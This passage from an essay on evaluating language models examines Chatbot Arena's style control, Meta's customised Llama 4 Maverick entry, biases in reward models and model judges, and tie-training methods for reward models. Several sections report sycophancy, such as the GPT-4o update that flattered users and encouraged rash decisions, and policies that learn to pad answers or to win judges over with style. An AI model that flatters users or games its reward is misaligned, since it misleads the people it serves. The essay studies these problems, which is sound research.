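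Another explanation is that some of these models can spend extra time reasoning before they answer. Scale found that the versions of Claude that did so beat the versions that did not on harder prompts. If a model reasons for longer when a question needs it, it will be slower on the questions where reasoning helps, and the regression will attribute the resulting improvement to the delay. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from joint second to seventh when Scale controlled for loading time alone, and some of that fall may be a penalty for reasoning. Controlling for a feature that everyone agrees has no value in itself can therefore also remove the effect of something valuable.

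OpenAI's o3 is a stronger case for style control. Its API did not consistently format answers in Markdown, and Scale showed users the raw output instead of instructing the model to format it. Controlling for formatting raised o3 from ninth to fifth. The ranking without style control partly reflected Scale's setup, which a developer could change with a line of instructions.

Style control may be useful even if style is not a bias. Prompting can usually make a model use fewer headings or give shorter answers, but it can't improve the model's knowledge of chemistry. A developer choosing a model to build on may therefore want to compare models with style held equal, even if style matters a great deal to the eventual users. The ordinary ranking is more useful to someone choosing a chatbot, who will probably never change the settings.

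### The current default and the exception for search

Style control began as an option and is now the default for Arena's Text ranking. Arena publishes tables with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th in the default Text ranking of 22 November 2026. It was 90th in the controlled table Arena published around that time and 42nd in the table without control.

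| Model | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42nd (1,458) | 90th (1,445) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 108th (1,424) | 159th (1,408) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 192nd (1,366) | 147th (1,414) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 253rd (1,298) | 199th (1,374) |

The two tables are from slightly different dates, so newly added models account for some of the movement in rank. The gaps between scores are more informative. Without style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 160 points, which corresponds to winning 72% of votes between them. With control, the lead is 71 points, or 60% of votes. More than half of the original lead is therefore associated with differences in length and formatting. The regression doesn't establish whether that portion reflects better responses or only more appealing presentation. The leaderboard's default setting determines whether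 most visitors see the lead with or without it.

Arena's search leaderboard is an exception. On 26 August 2025, Arena noted in its changelog that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes in ordinary chat. It returned the search ranking to the standard Bradley-Terry model, which does not control for style, while it studied the difference. The changelog lists no reversal up to late October 2026.

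The entry does not describe the differences. A different coefficient alone would not justify dropping style control, since one can fit a separate coefficient for search. Arena presumably doubted that the style features meant the same thing in search answers. A search answer may be longer because it reports more of what the model found, which is closer to substance than to style. If so, the same doubt applies to some requests in ordinary chat, such as one for a full list of side effects. The middle position in the dispute over reward models would predict this.

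### Too little control or too much

Some critics think that style control leaves most of style's influence on votes in place. The four original features are counts, and a model's style can sway voters in ways these counts don't measure. When Chen and colleagues added tone and emojis to the regression, the ranking changed again. But each added feature brings the regression closer to controlling for things that voters have good reason to care about. For example, a term for hedged wording would penalise a model that sounds confident because its answers are correct.

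Surge AI, which sells data labelling and so has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of free votes, argues that Arena's voters skim the answers and reward confident, well-formatted ones that are wrong. If this is common, no set of style terms can fix the ranking. Style control can estimate which model would have won with equal formatting, but it can't recover information about accuracy from voters who didn't check the facts. Labellers paid to check facts would be a better source on accuracy, but a worse one on what ordinary users like.

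The opposite complaint is that style control discards real preferences. Caoui's estimates of consumer surplus count the style terms as benefits to users, so a ranking that sets them aside omits a large part of what, on those estimates, users gained. LMSYS conceded a similar point when it introduced the method, writing that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". LMArena's 2025 funding announcement described style control as a way of showing how preferences differ once style is filtered out. That description is modest and defensible because it presents the two rankings as answers to different questions, without calling the controlled one the true ranking.

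A leaderboard can publish rankings with and without style control and let readers choose between them. A developer who trains a policy has to choose, because each answer gets one reward. Style control therefore isn't enough to show that a reward model should ignore style, which would also require showing that what the control removes is worth nothing to users. Nor is the ordinary ranking enough to prove that users want more lists.

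### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta gave Arena an "Experimental" version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it had released to the public. The experimental version entered the ranking in second place, and in fifth place with style control. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the released version to the ranking.

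The two versions scored far apart. The experimental version was six points above Gemini 2.5 Flash in sample results from the ordinary method, published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code. The released version was 130 points below the same Gemini model in Arena's 2026 table without style control. The comparison is rough because the results come from different sets of votes, but a gap of about 136 points would mean that the experimental version won 69% of votes against the released one.

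Style control moved the experimental version down only three places. If it isolated substance, we would expect it to remove most of an advantage that came from tuning a model to please voters. The size of the coefficients helps explain the small drop. With the 2024 values, a model one standard deviation above its rivals on length, headers, bold and lists together gains only 56 points, so the rest of the gap must come from something else.

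People who think that style control removes too little can point to the model's tone, and Chen and colleagues found that the model fell when they also controlled for tone and emojis. Those who think that control discards real preferences can reply that voters liked the model, that a company is free to build what people like, and that Meta's mistake was not releasing it. We can't tell from this case which side is right. Meta's tuning may also have improved the content of some answers, in which case part of the gap is due to substance by any definition.

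Arena left the formula unchanged and responded with a disclosure rule, which addresses the deception regardless of one's view of the style. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that makes a model available on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on Arena. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the released version.

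Style control does not stop companies from choosing a model by its votes. Singh and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies had tested many private versions on Arena and published only the scores they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that investors were judging companies by these scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several points. It also clarified that the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

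Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. After 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and reports the best result, that result will be about 22 points too high on average. In the November 2026 ranking, 23 points separated first place from sixth. Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which should remove this kind of error.

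When a company chooses a version that voters really do prefer, new votes do not remove that version's advantage. Arena still lets companies test several versions in private. Because the default ranking now controls for length and formatting, a company gains little by choosing the version with the most lists. It gains more by choosing the one whose warmth or confidence wins votes, since the four original features do not measure either. Training against a reward model that ignores only length and formatting likewise favors warmth or confidence over extra lists.

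## Whether readers want the style or are misled by it

Votes alone don't show why people prefer a style, but it can help to test whether the preference changes when readers check the facts, take more time or know the subject. If it disappears, it probably depended on a mistake. If it remains, there is good reason to treat the style as something readers want.

Checking whether readers change their choice after learning of an error is an easy test to misapply. Suppose a cook chooses a numbered recipe for soft-boiled eggs that gives a boiling time of sixteen minutes over a plain one with the right time, then switches after learning of the error. The switch shows that the cook cares more about the egg than the layout, but not that liking numbered steps was a mistake, because the cook might still choose them if both recipes were right. To test the style itself, researchers have to keep the facts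 the same in both answers, or ask readers what they believe as well as what they prefer.

Using experts as the informed readers is also a problem, because experts need less help. The signals that Richter and colleagues studied mainly helped newcomers to a subject, so an expert's indifference to headings is poor evidence that a beginner is wrong to want them.

### Readers who miss the errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected by hand those that did not follow instructions. Some answers were right, while others had minor factual errors, major factual errors, or the spelling and grammar of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors told people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to try "Floga", a mixture of yoga and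 flute-playing.

The raters were 377 crowd workers, 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts, and two language models. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds, so the study is more a test of careful against quick reading than of expertise. The table gives Elo ratings for six of the twelve kinds.

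| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, 100 words, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |

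By the Elo formula, crowd workers would choose the long correct answer over the long one with major errors only 59% of the time, and experts would do so 83% of the time. Crowd workers also rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, giving it a 58% chance of winning. Experts reversed that order and gave the short correct answer a 69% chance. The expert ratings are rough, because experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and each rating has a standard error of about 60 points. The reversal could be partly chance, but the experts' 270-point gap between the long correct answer and the long one with major errors probably isn't.

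Careful reading did not remove the preference for length. Between two correct answers, experts favoured the longer by 133 points and crowd workers by 121. By this test, readers want the length rather than being misled by it, which makes sense because 100 words can hold more useful advice than 50. Wu and Aji report that experts leaned towards longer answers less than any other raters did, perhaps because they sometimes rejected a longer answer for its errors.

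In a second round, the raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, crowd workers rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955, while experts rated them 1040 and 787. The crowd workers seem to have missed the errors even when asked about accuracy, rather than noticing them and liking the answers anyway. Votes of this kind are poor evidence of what people would choose if they knew what was true.

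### How length and confidence raise belief

A hurried reader might miss the coffee advice in any layout, so an experiment to show that style misleads people has to vary the style and measure what readers believe.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers varied the length of the explanation, which was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing, and whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Every question appeared about equally often in each version, so neither length nor stated confidence was related to whether the answer was right.

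Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 on this ability with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The score is the chance that a reader rates a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50. Most readers could not have checked the content. When readers in the multiple-choice experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The result therefore applies to readers who don't know the subject, who are also the people most likely to ask.

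Confident wording also had a strong effect, and readers responded to it sensibly, since "I am sure" is normally a reason to believe someone. It misled them in this experiment because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the truth. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, readers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A reward model would lose this benefit if it ignored confident wording altogether, instead of just not rewarding confidence that the language model's accuracy doesn't justify.

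Detail can also persuade when it has no basis. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of a system's recommendations. They favoured a version whose account of the user's tastes and how the system worked could not have been correct. Ratings also rose with word count (correlation of 0.46).

Taking more time does not reliably help readers judge claims correctly. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation between how long people took to judge a claim and whether they were right (0.10). Among people who had only a model's explanation to go on, slower judgements tended to be less accurate (−0.54). Harder claims may take longer to judge, so this doesn't show that taking more time makes people less accurate. But rereading a persuasive explanation doesn't verify it.

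Readers' knowledge of the subject may matter more, and citations are a possible example. Voters in *Search Arena* (2025) rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined two sets of judgements on answers to research questions, where the judges are more likely to know the field. These judges preferred fewer citations from more varied sources, and marked an answer down when its citations didn't match its reference list. The two studies measure different things, so the contrast is only suggestive.

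### What model judges reward

Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to compare models and label preference pairs, but the table above shows a problem with this. GPT-4 was much better than the crowd at penalising major errors, yet it still rated a fluent answer full of them above a correct answer with bad grammar.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied the judges in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares other models' answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked four judges to rate correctness, completeness, conciseness, safety and style, and to give an overall verdict. Across the models tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

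The figure for style may overstate style's influence, because the same judge gave all the scores and may have marked up the style of answers it already preferred. In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by making a single kind of change to all of one model's answers and measuring how much its benchmark score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
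| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison between sarcasm and error is not entirely fair, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected one fact. Many people would also reject an assistant that set out to annoy them. The penalty for brevity is harder to defend. The instructions for shortening an answer forbade removing or changing any factual claim, yet the judge treated the shortened answer as far worse than one with a false statement.

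Feuer and colleagues also compared the judges' preferences with SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known right answers. After direct preference optimisation, one model's score from the Arena-Hard judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, and its instruction-following score hardly changed. Two other models also scored higher with the judge and lower on knowledge, while their safety scores barely moved.

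The answers may have become more pleasant to read, which none of the 19 benchmarks measures, and someone who values style could count that as a benefit. In that case, the judge's higher scores should count as a gain in presentation, but developers often report such scores as evidence of better reasoning or accuracy.

### Where reward models depart from people

The evidence so far concerns errors that raters missed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether reward models favor the same styles as the people they are supposed to represent. It covered five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

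For each feature, the study used 100 questions and two versions of an answer to each. GPT-4o first rewrote an ordinary answer to add the feature, for example by lengthening it and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The study compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so that any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting should be present in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants who had to justify their choices in writing, which probably made them more careful than ordinary voters. The questions about vagueness concerned research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew the subject, as the test of informed preference requires, but they also knew the study's purpose.

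The table compares their choices with those of four open reward models before and after retraining. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which a reward model and the human majority chose differently.

| Feature added | People chose it | Reward models chose it | After retraining | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% | 79.5% | +4.7 points |
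| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 44.9% | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 21.7% | −17.1 |
| Vagueness | much less often | about 61% | about 31% | −22.8 |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often | down 7.9 points | +3.8 |

The length results show a bias even if style is a real preference. The comparison uses people's own choices as the standard, whereas the theory behind tie training assumes that length is worthless. Two-thirds of people prefer the shorter version, but the reward models score the longer one higher 60% of the time, so the models must disagree with the majority on at least 26% of the pairs. A policy trained against such a model would learn to pad its answers, even though most readers prefer shorter ones.

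This also helps explain why the experts in Wu and Aji's study liked longer answers, since the extra words in those answers could carry extra information. When the researchers here tried to add words without adding information, most people chose the shorter version.

People chose the sycophantic answer in about half the pairs, so a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them half the time. The reward models disagreed 40.6% of the time. They chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but were little better than chance at picking the pairs in which people preferred them, which is the kind of error that the middle position predicts.

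The reward models' training data help explain why the models favor jargon. In 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because technical language tends to come with technical knowledge. In the controlled pairs, where rewriting kept the content roughly the same, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time in the training data, and people preferred them even more strongly in the controlled pairs. Having to justify their choices in writing may have contributed to this preference, because "it's easier to read" is an easy reason to give.

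The retraining method, counterfactual data augmentation, starts from ordinary preference pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o adds the feature to the losing answer, and the reward model then trains on the new pair, with the winner unchanged. The method worked well for vagueness and jargon, which people did want less of. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

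The reward models' preference for structure already matched people's, and retraining raised disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%. With about 100 pairs per feature, this rise could be chance, as could the smaller changes for length and sycophancy. But one would expect over-correction, because the answer with the feature always loses in this training, unlike in tie training. A developer who uses this method needs to measure what people want first, and apply it only to features that the reward model overrates.

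### Approval on the spot and later judgement

People may also approve of an answer when they read it and change their minds a few days later. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that users found overly flattering, and it began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also endorsed users' doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

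OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In a trial before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. OpenAI released the model because users had approved, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

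The comparison is imperfect because the users who liked the model in the trial may not be the ones who objected after the release, and part of the later judgement was the company's own. Still, users' immediate approval did not predict the judgement a week later, and the people who had spent longest with the model had been the first to have doubts. Users objected to the flattery within days, and the company returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Some people were still asking for GPT-4o's warmth months after its removal.

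Later judgement can only correct the mistakes that people discover. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or accepted judgements that weren't theirs, often with expressions of regret. But it was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

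These ratings cover whole conversations and reflect content at least as much as style. But they show a limit of the test, because a preference can last for months if nothing reveals the mistake behind it. To supply the missing information, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after a user takes a chatbot's advice, such as whether a product they bought meets their needs, and collecting feedback only once the outcome is known. This method suits advice with a clear result but would be harder to apply to tone.

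### Warmth and agreement

An answer can be warm without flattering the user, although flattery makes people distrust warmth. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Two other language models then scored how much each answer soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's account of who or what was to blame.

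The friend and therapist roles both made the answers more soothing. Compared with the default, answers in the friend role endorsed the user's account more, and answers in the therapist role endorsed it less. Soothing and endorsement were almost uncorrelated across all the answers (0.04), so a developer could reward soothing without rewarding endorsement if the reward model can distinguish the two.

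Ordinary readers have trouble spotting endorsement. In a test with 94 American adults, the majority caught only 18 of 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The adults rated the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. So they did not favor the endorsing answers, but a developer using their ratings would have no reason to avoid those answers. Endorsement is hard to judge even with training, since the two clinical raters agreed on it much less than on soothing. A user who has been treated badly may also deserve to hear it.

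Some evidence suggests that experts also like a warm manner. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated language models' answers above therapists' answers, and found them clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. The answers differed in content as well as manner, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. The therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information, which suggests that they could like how an answer read without trusting it for other uses.

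### Which preferences hold up

The case for bias is strongest for vagueness and jargon, because careful readers mostly reject both, while reward models still score them higher. Correcting this doesn't require overruling what users want. The same applies to padding, but not to length itself, because readers who notice errors still prefer a longer answer when the extra words add information. However, the jargon result comes from general readers, and a specialist might reasonably choose the technical version.

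The bias toward unearned confidence is a different kind because people have it too. They believe a confident answer more whether or not it is right, so a reward model that matched their votes perfectly would still reward unearned confidence. Correcting this means departing from what users choose, but it is easy to justify because hardly anyone wants to be confident in a wrong answer.

The case for treating a preference for structure as a bias is weak. Careful readers choose structured responses about as often as reward models do, and the reading experiments with headings suggest why. The remaining concern is that reward models favor lists where they don't belong, such as in a letter of condolence. The 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena provide little evidence about such cases.

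Warmth is the least settled case. The preference for it has largely persisted among people who have used a model for months, and professional knowledge doesn't seem to remove it. But the studies of warmth have not held the content fixed, which the studies of jargon and length tried to do, and readers are bad at noticing when a warm answer agrees with them too readily.

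## Whether a rewrite in another style is equally good

Developers who make tie pairs by restyling an answer usually have a language model rewrite it. The tie label is right only if the rewrite kept the content and nobody has good reason to prefer either version. A careful reader can check the content by comparing the two texts, but can't tell from the texts alone whether they are equally good for the people who will read them.

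### What each method declares irrelevant

The most cautious pairs differ only in markup. Sun and colleagues, whose method suppresses a reward model's response to formatting, match a Markdown answer with a plain copy and treat the gap between their scores as the bias:

$$\Delta(x) = r(x,y^{\text{Markdown}}) - r(x,y^{\text{plain}})$$

The two versions use the same words, so their content is almost certainly the same. But the definition counts any difference in their scores as bias, even if a reader might score a comparison higher because it is set out as a table.

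Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes were paraphrases by Meta's Llama 3 70B. Others added quotation marks or typing errors, or shortened the variable names in a program. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, correct answers always gave the result in a box and wrong ones gave it under a heading. Another change swapped these formats, which could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

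In this test, Wu and colleagues mostly looked at whether a reward model still ranked the two answers in the same order. They did not require equal scores before and after a change, because an answer wrapped in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably has worse style, which would justify a lower score. Their training method is stricter. For each answer $y$ with a human rating $s$, they add a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and minimise the average of

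$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The second term penalises any difference between the two scores, so a clumsy paraphrase is supposed to score as well as a graceful original. The table compares this method with standard training. The first two columns of figures give accuracy before and after the changes, and the last gives the points lost on paraphrases alone.

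| Category | Standard training | Trained on paraphrases | Loss on paraphrases (standard → trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The new reward model lost less accuracy when the inputs changed, but it was less accurate on the unaltered benchmark in every category. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models overfit the original benchmark, so the lower accuracy there may not be a real loss. The last column is harder to explain. Training on paraphrases roughly halved the accuracy lost to the other changes in both chat categories, but it did almost nothing to reduce the loss from paraphrases themselves in Chat Hard and Reasoning. The model may have become less sensitive to small differences of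 any kind, rather than learning that wording doesn't matter.

Each reward model selected the best of many answers, either for direct use or for further training. The answers produced with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced with the other. The judge was again Llama 3 70B, which also wrote the paraphrases used to train the new reward model, so it may have favoured wording that the reward model was trained to accept.

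Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create ties without rewriting any answers. They take two answers written for other prompts, put them under a new prompt and label them a tie. If the prompt asks how to boil an egg, a formatted essay on Schrödinger's cat and a plain paragraph about necklaces are equally useless. They also add pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different one, even if annotators rejected the winner in its original comparison. These pairs train the reward model to ignore only features that would raise an answer's score whatever the prompt. The model can still learn that numbered steps suit recipes, so the method fits the middle position better than paraphrasing does.

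Training on these pairs also affected ordinary answers, although a reward model could have fit the pairs by ignoring style only when an answer was off the subject. The accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, gaining 14 points on Chat Hard and losing 4 on Reasoning. A policy trained on its choices wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, down from 2,416. In a test that adjusts for length, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

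The ties contributed little to the gain. Without them, the win rate was 51.7% and the answers were just as short. Most of the gain apparently came from pairs in which a relevant answer beat an irrelevant one. Those pairs balance the styles of winners and losers without anyone having to judge two answers equally good.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that trains a reward model on both deliberate changes to substance and ties between irrelevant answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists what determines quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy. It then writes versions of an answer that are better or worse on one item from the list, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also puts the same pairs under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the clearer of two answers is also longer,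 the reward model learns to prefer it under the original question, while the tie under the unrelated question teaches the model to disregard its length.

With Crome, nobody has to name the style features to remove. Instead, Gemini lists what determines an answer's quality, and the theory behind the method assumes that nothing else affects the answer's true reward. Leaving a style feature off the list therefore amounts to choosing it for removal. If Gemini omits warmth for a question about grief, the theory treats warmth as spurious.

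A pairwise reward model built on Gemma 2 9B scored 87.8% on RewardBench with Crome, 82.5% with Liu and colleagues' method and 81.2% with ordinary training. Srivastava and colleagues also compared several kinds of tie, and all of them worked better than using no ties. Ties between irrelevant answers gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties in which a model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content but left its other features alone. Srivastava and colleagues are wary of plain paraphrases because rewording an answer may inadvertently change its content.

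RewardBench and reWordBench mostly test whether a reward model can pick the answer with better substance. Gains on them, like gains on RM-Bench, are therefore little evidence about whether the tied answers were equally good to read.

### What a rewriter changes without being asked

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when they told it to change only one other thing. In one experiment, they added typos only to the film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. One review that began with a vowel and had typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

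Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite. The review begins with a vowel again, but the typos do not come back, and the score is still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, that the vowel has no effect. If $\text{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that has a trait and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ one that lacks it, the estimated effect for answers that originally had the trait is the average of

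$$r\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

When both texts being compared are GPT-4o rewrites, any change that GPT-4o makes to every text appears in both and cancels out. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimated penalty for opening with a vowel grew when they used a single rewrite but stayed near zero when they used two. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites for the same reason in their study of jargon and vagueness.

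Reber and colleagues prove that the cancellation works under two assumptions. The rewriter's unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the reward model must simply add the value of those changes to the value of the trait. Correcting typos plausibly meets both conditions. Lengthening an answer and then shortening it may not, because the rewriter may add examples when lengthening and drop qualifications when shortening. The errors also cancel only on average. That is enough to measure a bias, but a developer who trains on ties needs each pair to be close to equal.

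Reber and colleagues found that length had a much smaller effect on the scores of several leading reward models when they estimated it by rewriting responses twice than when they simply compared existing long and short answers. They suggest that the reported bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. A developer who relied on them could try to remove a bias that mostly doesn't exist. One reward model, designed to correct biases in FsfairX, seems to have reduced the length bias by less than the simple comparison indicated, and may also have started to penalise complexity.

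Methods that rewrite only once leave the rewriter's incidental changes in just one answer of the pair. To make candidate ties for their selection method, Moya and colleagues transform the preferred answer while "approximately preserving" its core features, then pair the result with the original. If a language model rewrites the answer, training on random labels teaches the reward model to ignore every difference between the two versions, which could include a corrected error or a missing caveat. If both answers were rewrites, the changes common to both would no longer distinguish them.

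### One style trait brings others with it

Even a rewriter that makes no stray corrections may not be able to change one trait without changing others. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied twelve traits that researchers often request from chatbots, including concise, expert, friendly and polite. They used GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B to answer the opening messages of conversations, half from people with a task and half from everyday chat. For each message, they collected one answer with no style instruction and five for each trait, for a total of 12,200 answers. Qwen3-8B then compared the styled answers with the neutral ones on every trait. If it chose the styled answers 50% of the time, the instruction had no effect on that trait.

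Answers written to be concise were judged more expert only 25.6% of the time and more helpful only 23.2%. Asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient (66.0%), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

Cho and colleagues tried to repair some of these side effects by requesting both traits. With "concise" alone, Llama 3's answers beat the neutral ones 81% of the time on concision and 28% on expertise. With "concise and expert", the figures were 48% and 71%, so adding "expert" restored expertise but removed the gain in concision. Steering the model's internal activity towards expertise did worse on both traits, at 37% and 66%. Efficiency and politeness were compatible. When Qwen was asked for both instead of politeness alone, its win rate on politeness rose from 70% to 98%.

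These were new answers, not rewrites of the same facts, so the concise ones may have seemed less expert because they contained less information. The judge was also a small language model, and human readers might have rated the answers differently. Feuer and colleagues found that model judges can penalise brevity heavily.

The result still points to a risk in training reward models on ties. Two answers chosen to differ in length may also differ in how expert they sound, and training on them as a tie would teach the reward model to ignore both differences. Ignoring how expert an answer sounds helps if it only impresses people, but it discards useful information if specialists use the vocabulary to tell whether an answer is at the right level.

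### Same facts, different readers

Suppose that a patient asks a chatbot to explain a biopsy report. A blunt answer might be:

> You have pancreatic cancer. It has spread to your liver. It can't be cured. Chemotherapy may slow it. Most people with this diagnosis live less than a year.

A gentle answer could give the same facts:

> I'm so sorry. This is very hard news. The report shows pancreatic cancer, and it has spread to your liver. It can't be cured, though chemotherapy may slow it. Most people with this diagnosis live less than a year. We can go through any part of this as slowly as you like.

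The answers are equally good for an oncologist checking their accuracy or a clerk copying the diagnosis into a record. They are probably not equally good for a patient reading alone, who may need the sympathetic first sentence to take in the rest. Another patient may find sympathy from a machine grating and prefer the blunt version.

If 80 of 100 patients choose the gentle answer, ordinary training gives it a bonus of $\log(80/20)$, or 1.39 points. If we add 100 copies of the pair as ties with random labels, the gentle answer wins about 130 of 200 comparisons and its bonus falls to 0.62. The reward model then predicts patients' choices less accurately, and if the patients have good reasons for their choice, there is no benefit in return. If 50 patients choose each version, ordinary training already gives no bonus and the tie label matches the average, although every patient may prefer one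 version to the other.

Liu and colleagues' ties avoid this problem. As answers to a question about boiling an egg, both versions are useless to everyone, so the tie label is correct, and the reward model can still learn that gentleness suits a diagnosis. For the same reason, these ties offer less protection against a preference that is misguided only in certain contexts, such as a liking for gentle answers that leave out the prognosis.

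A language model told to make the blunt version gentler could also introduce that omission by accident, for example by replacing "can't be cured" with "serious". The oncologist would no longer judge the two versions equally good, but the patient might not know that anything was missing.

### Why preference data cannot decide

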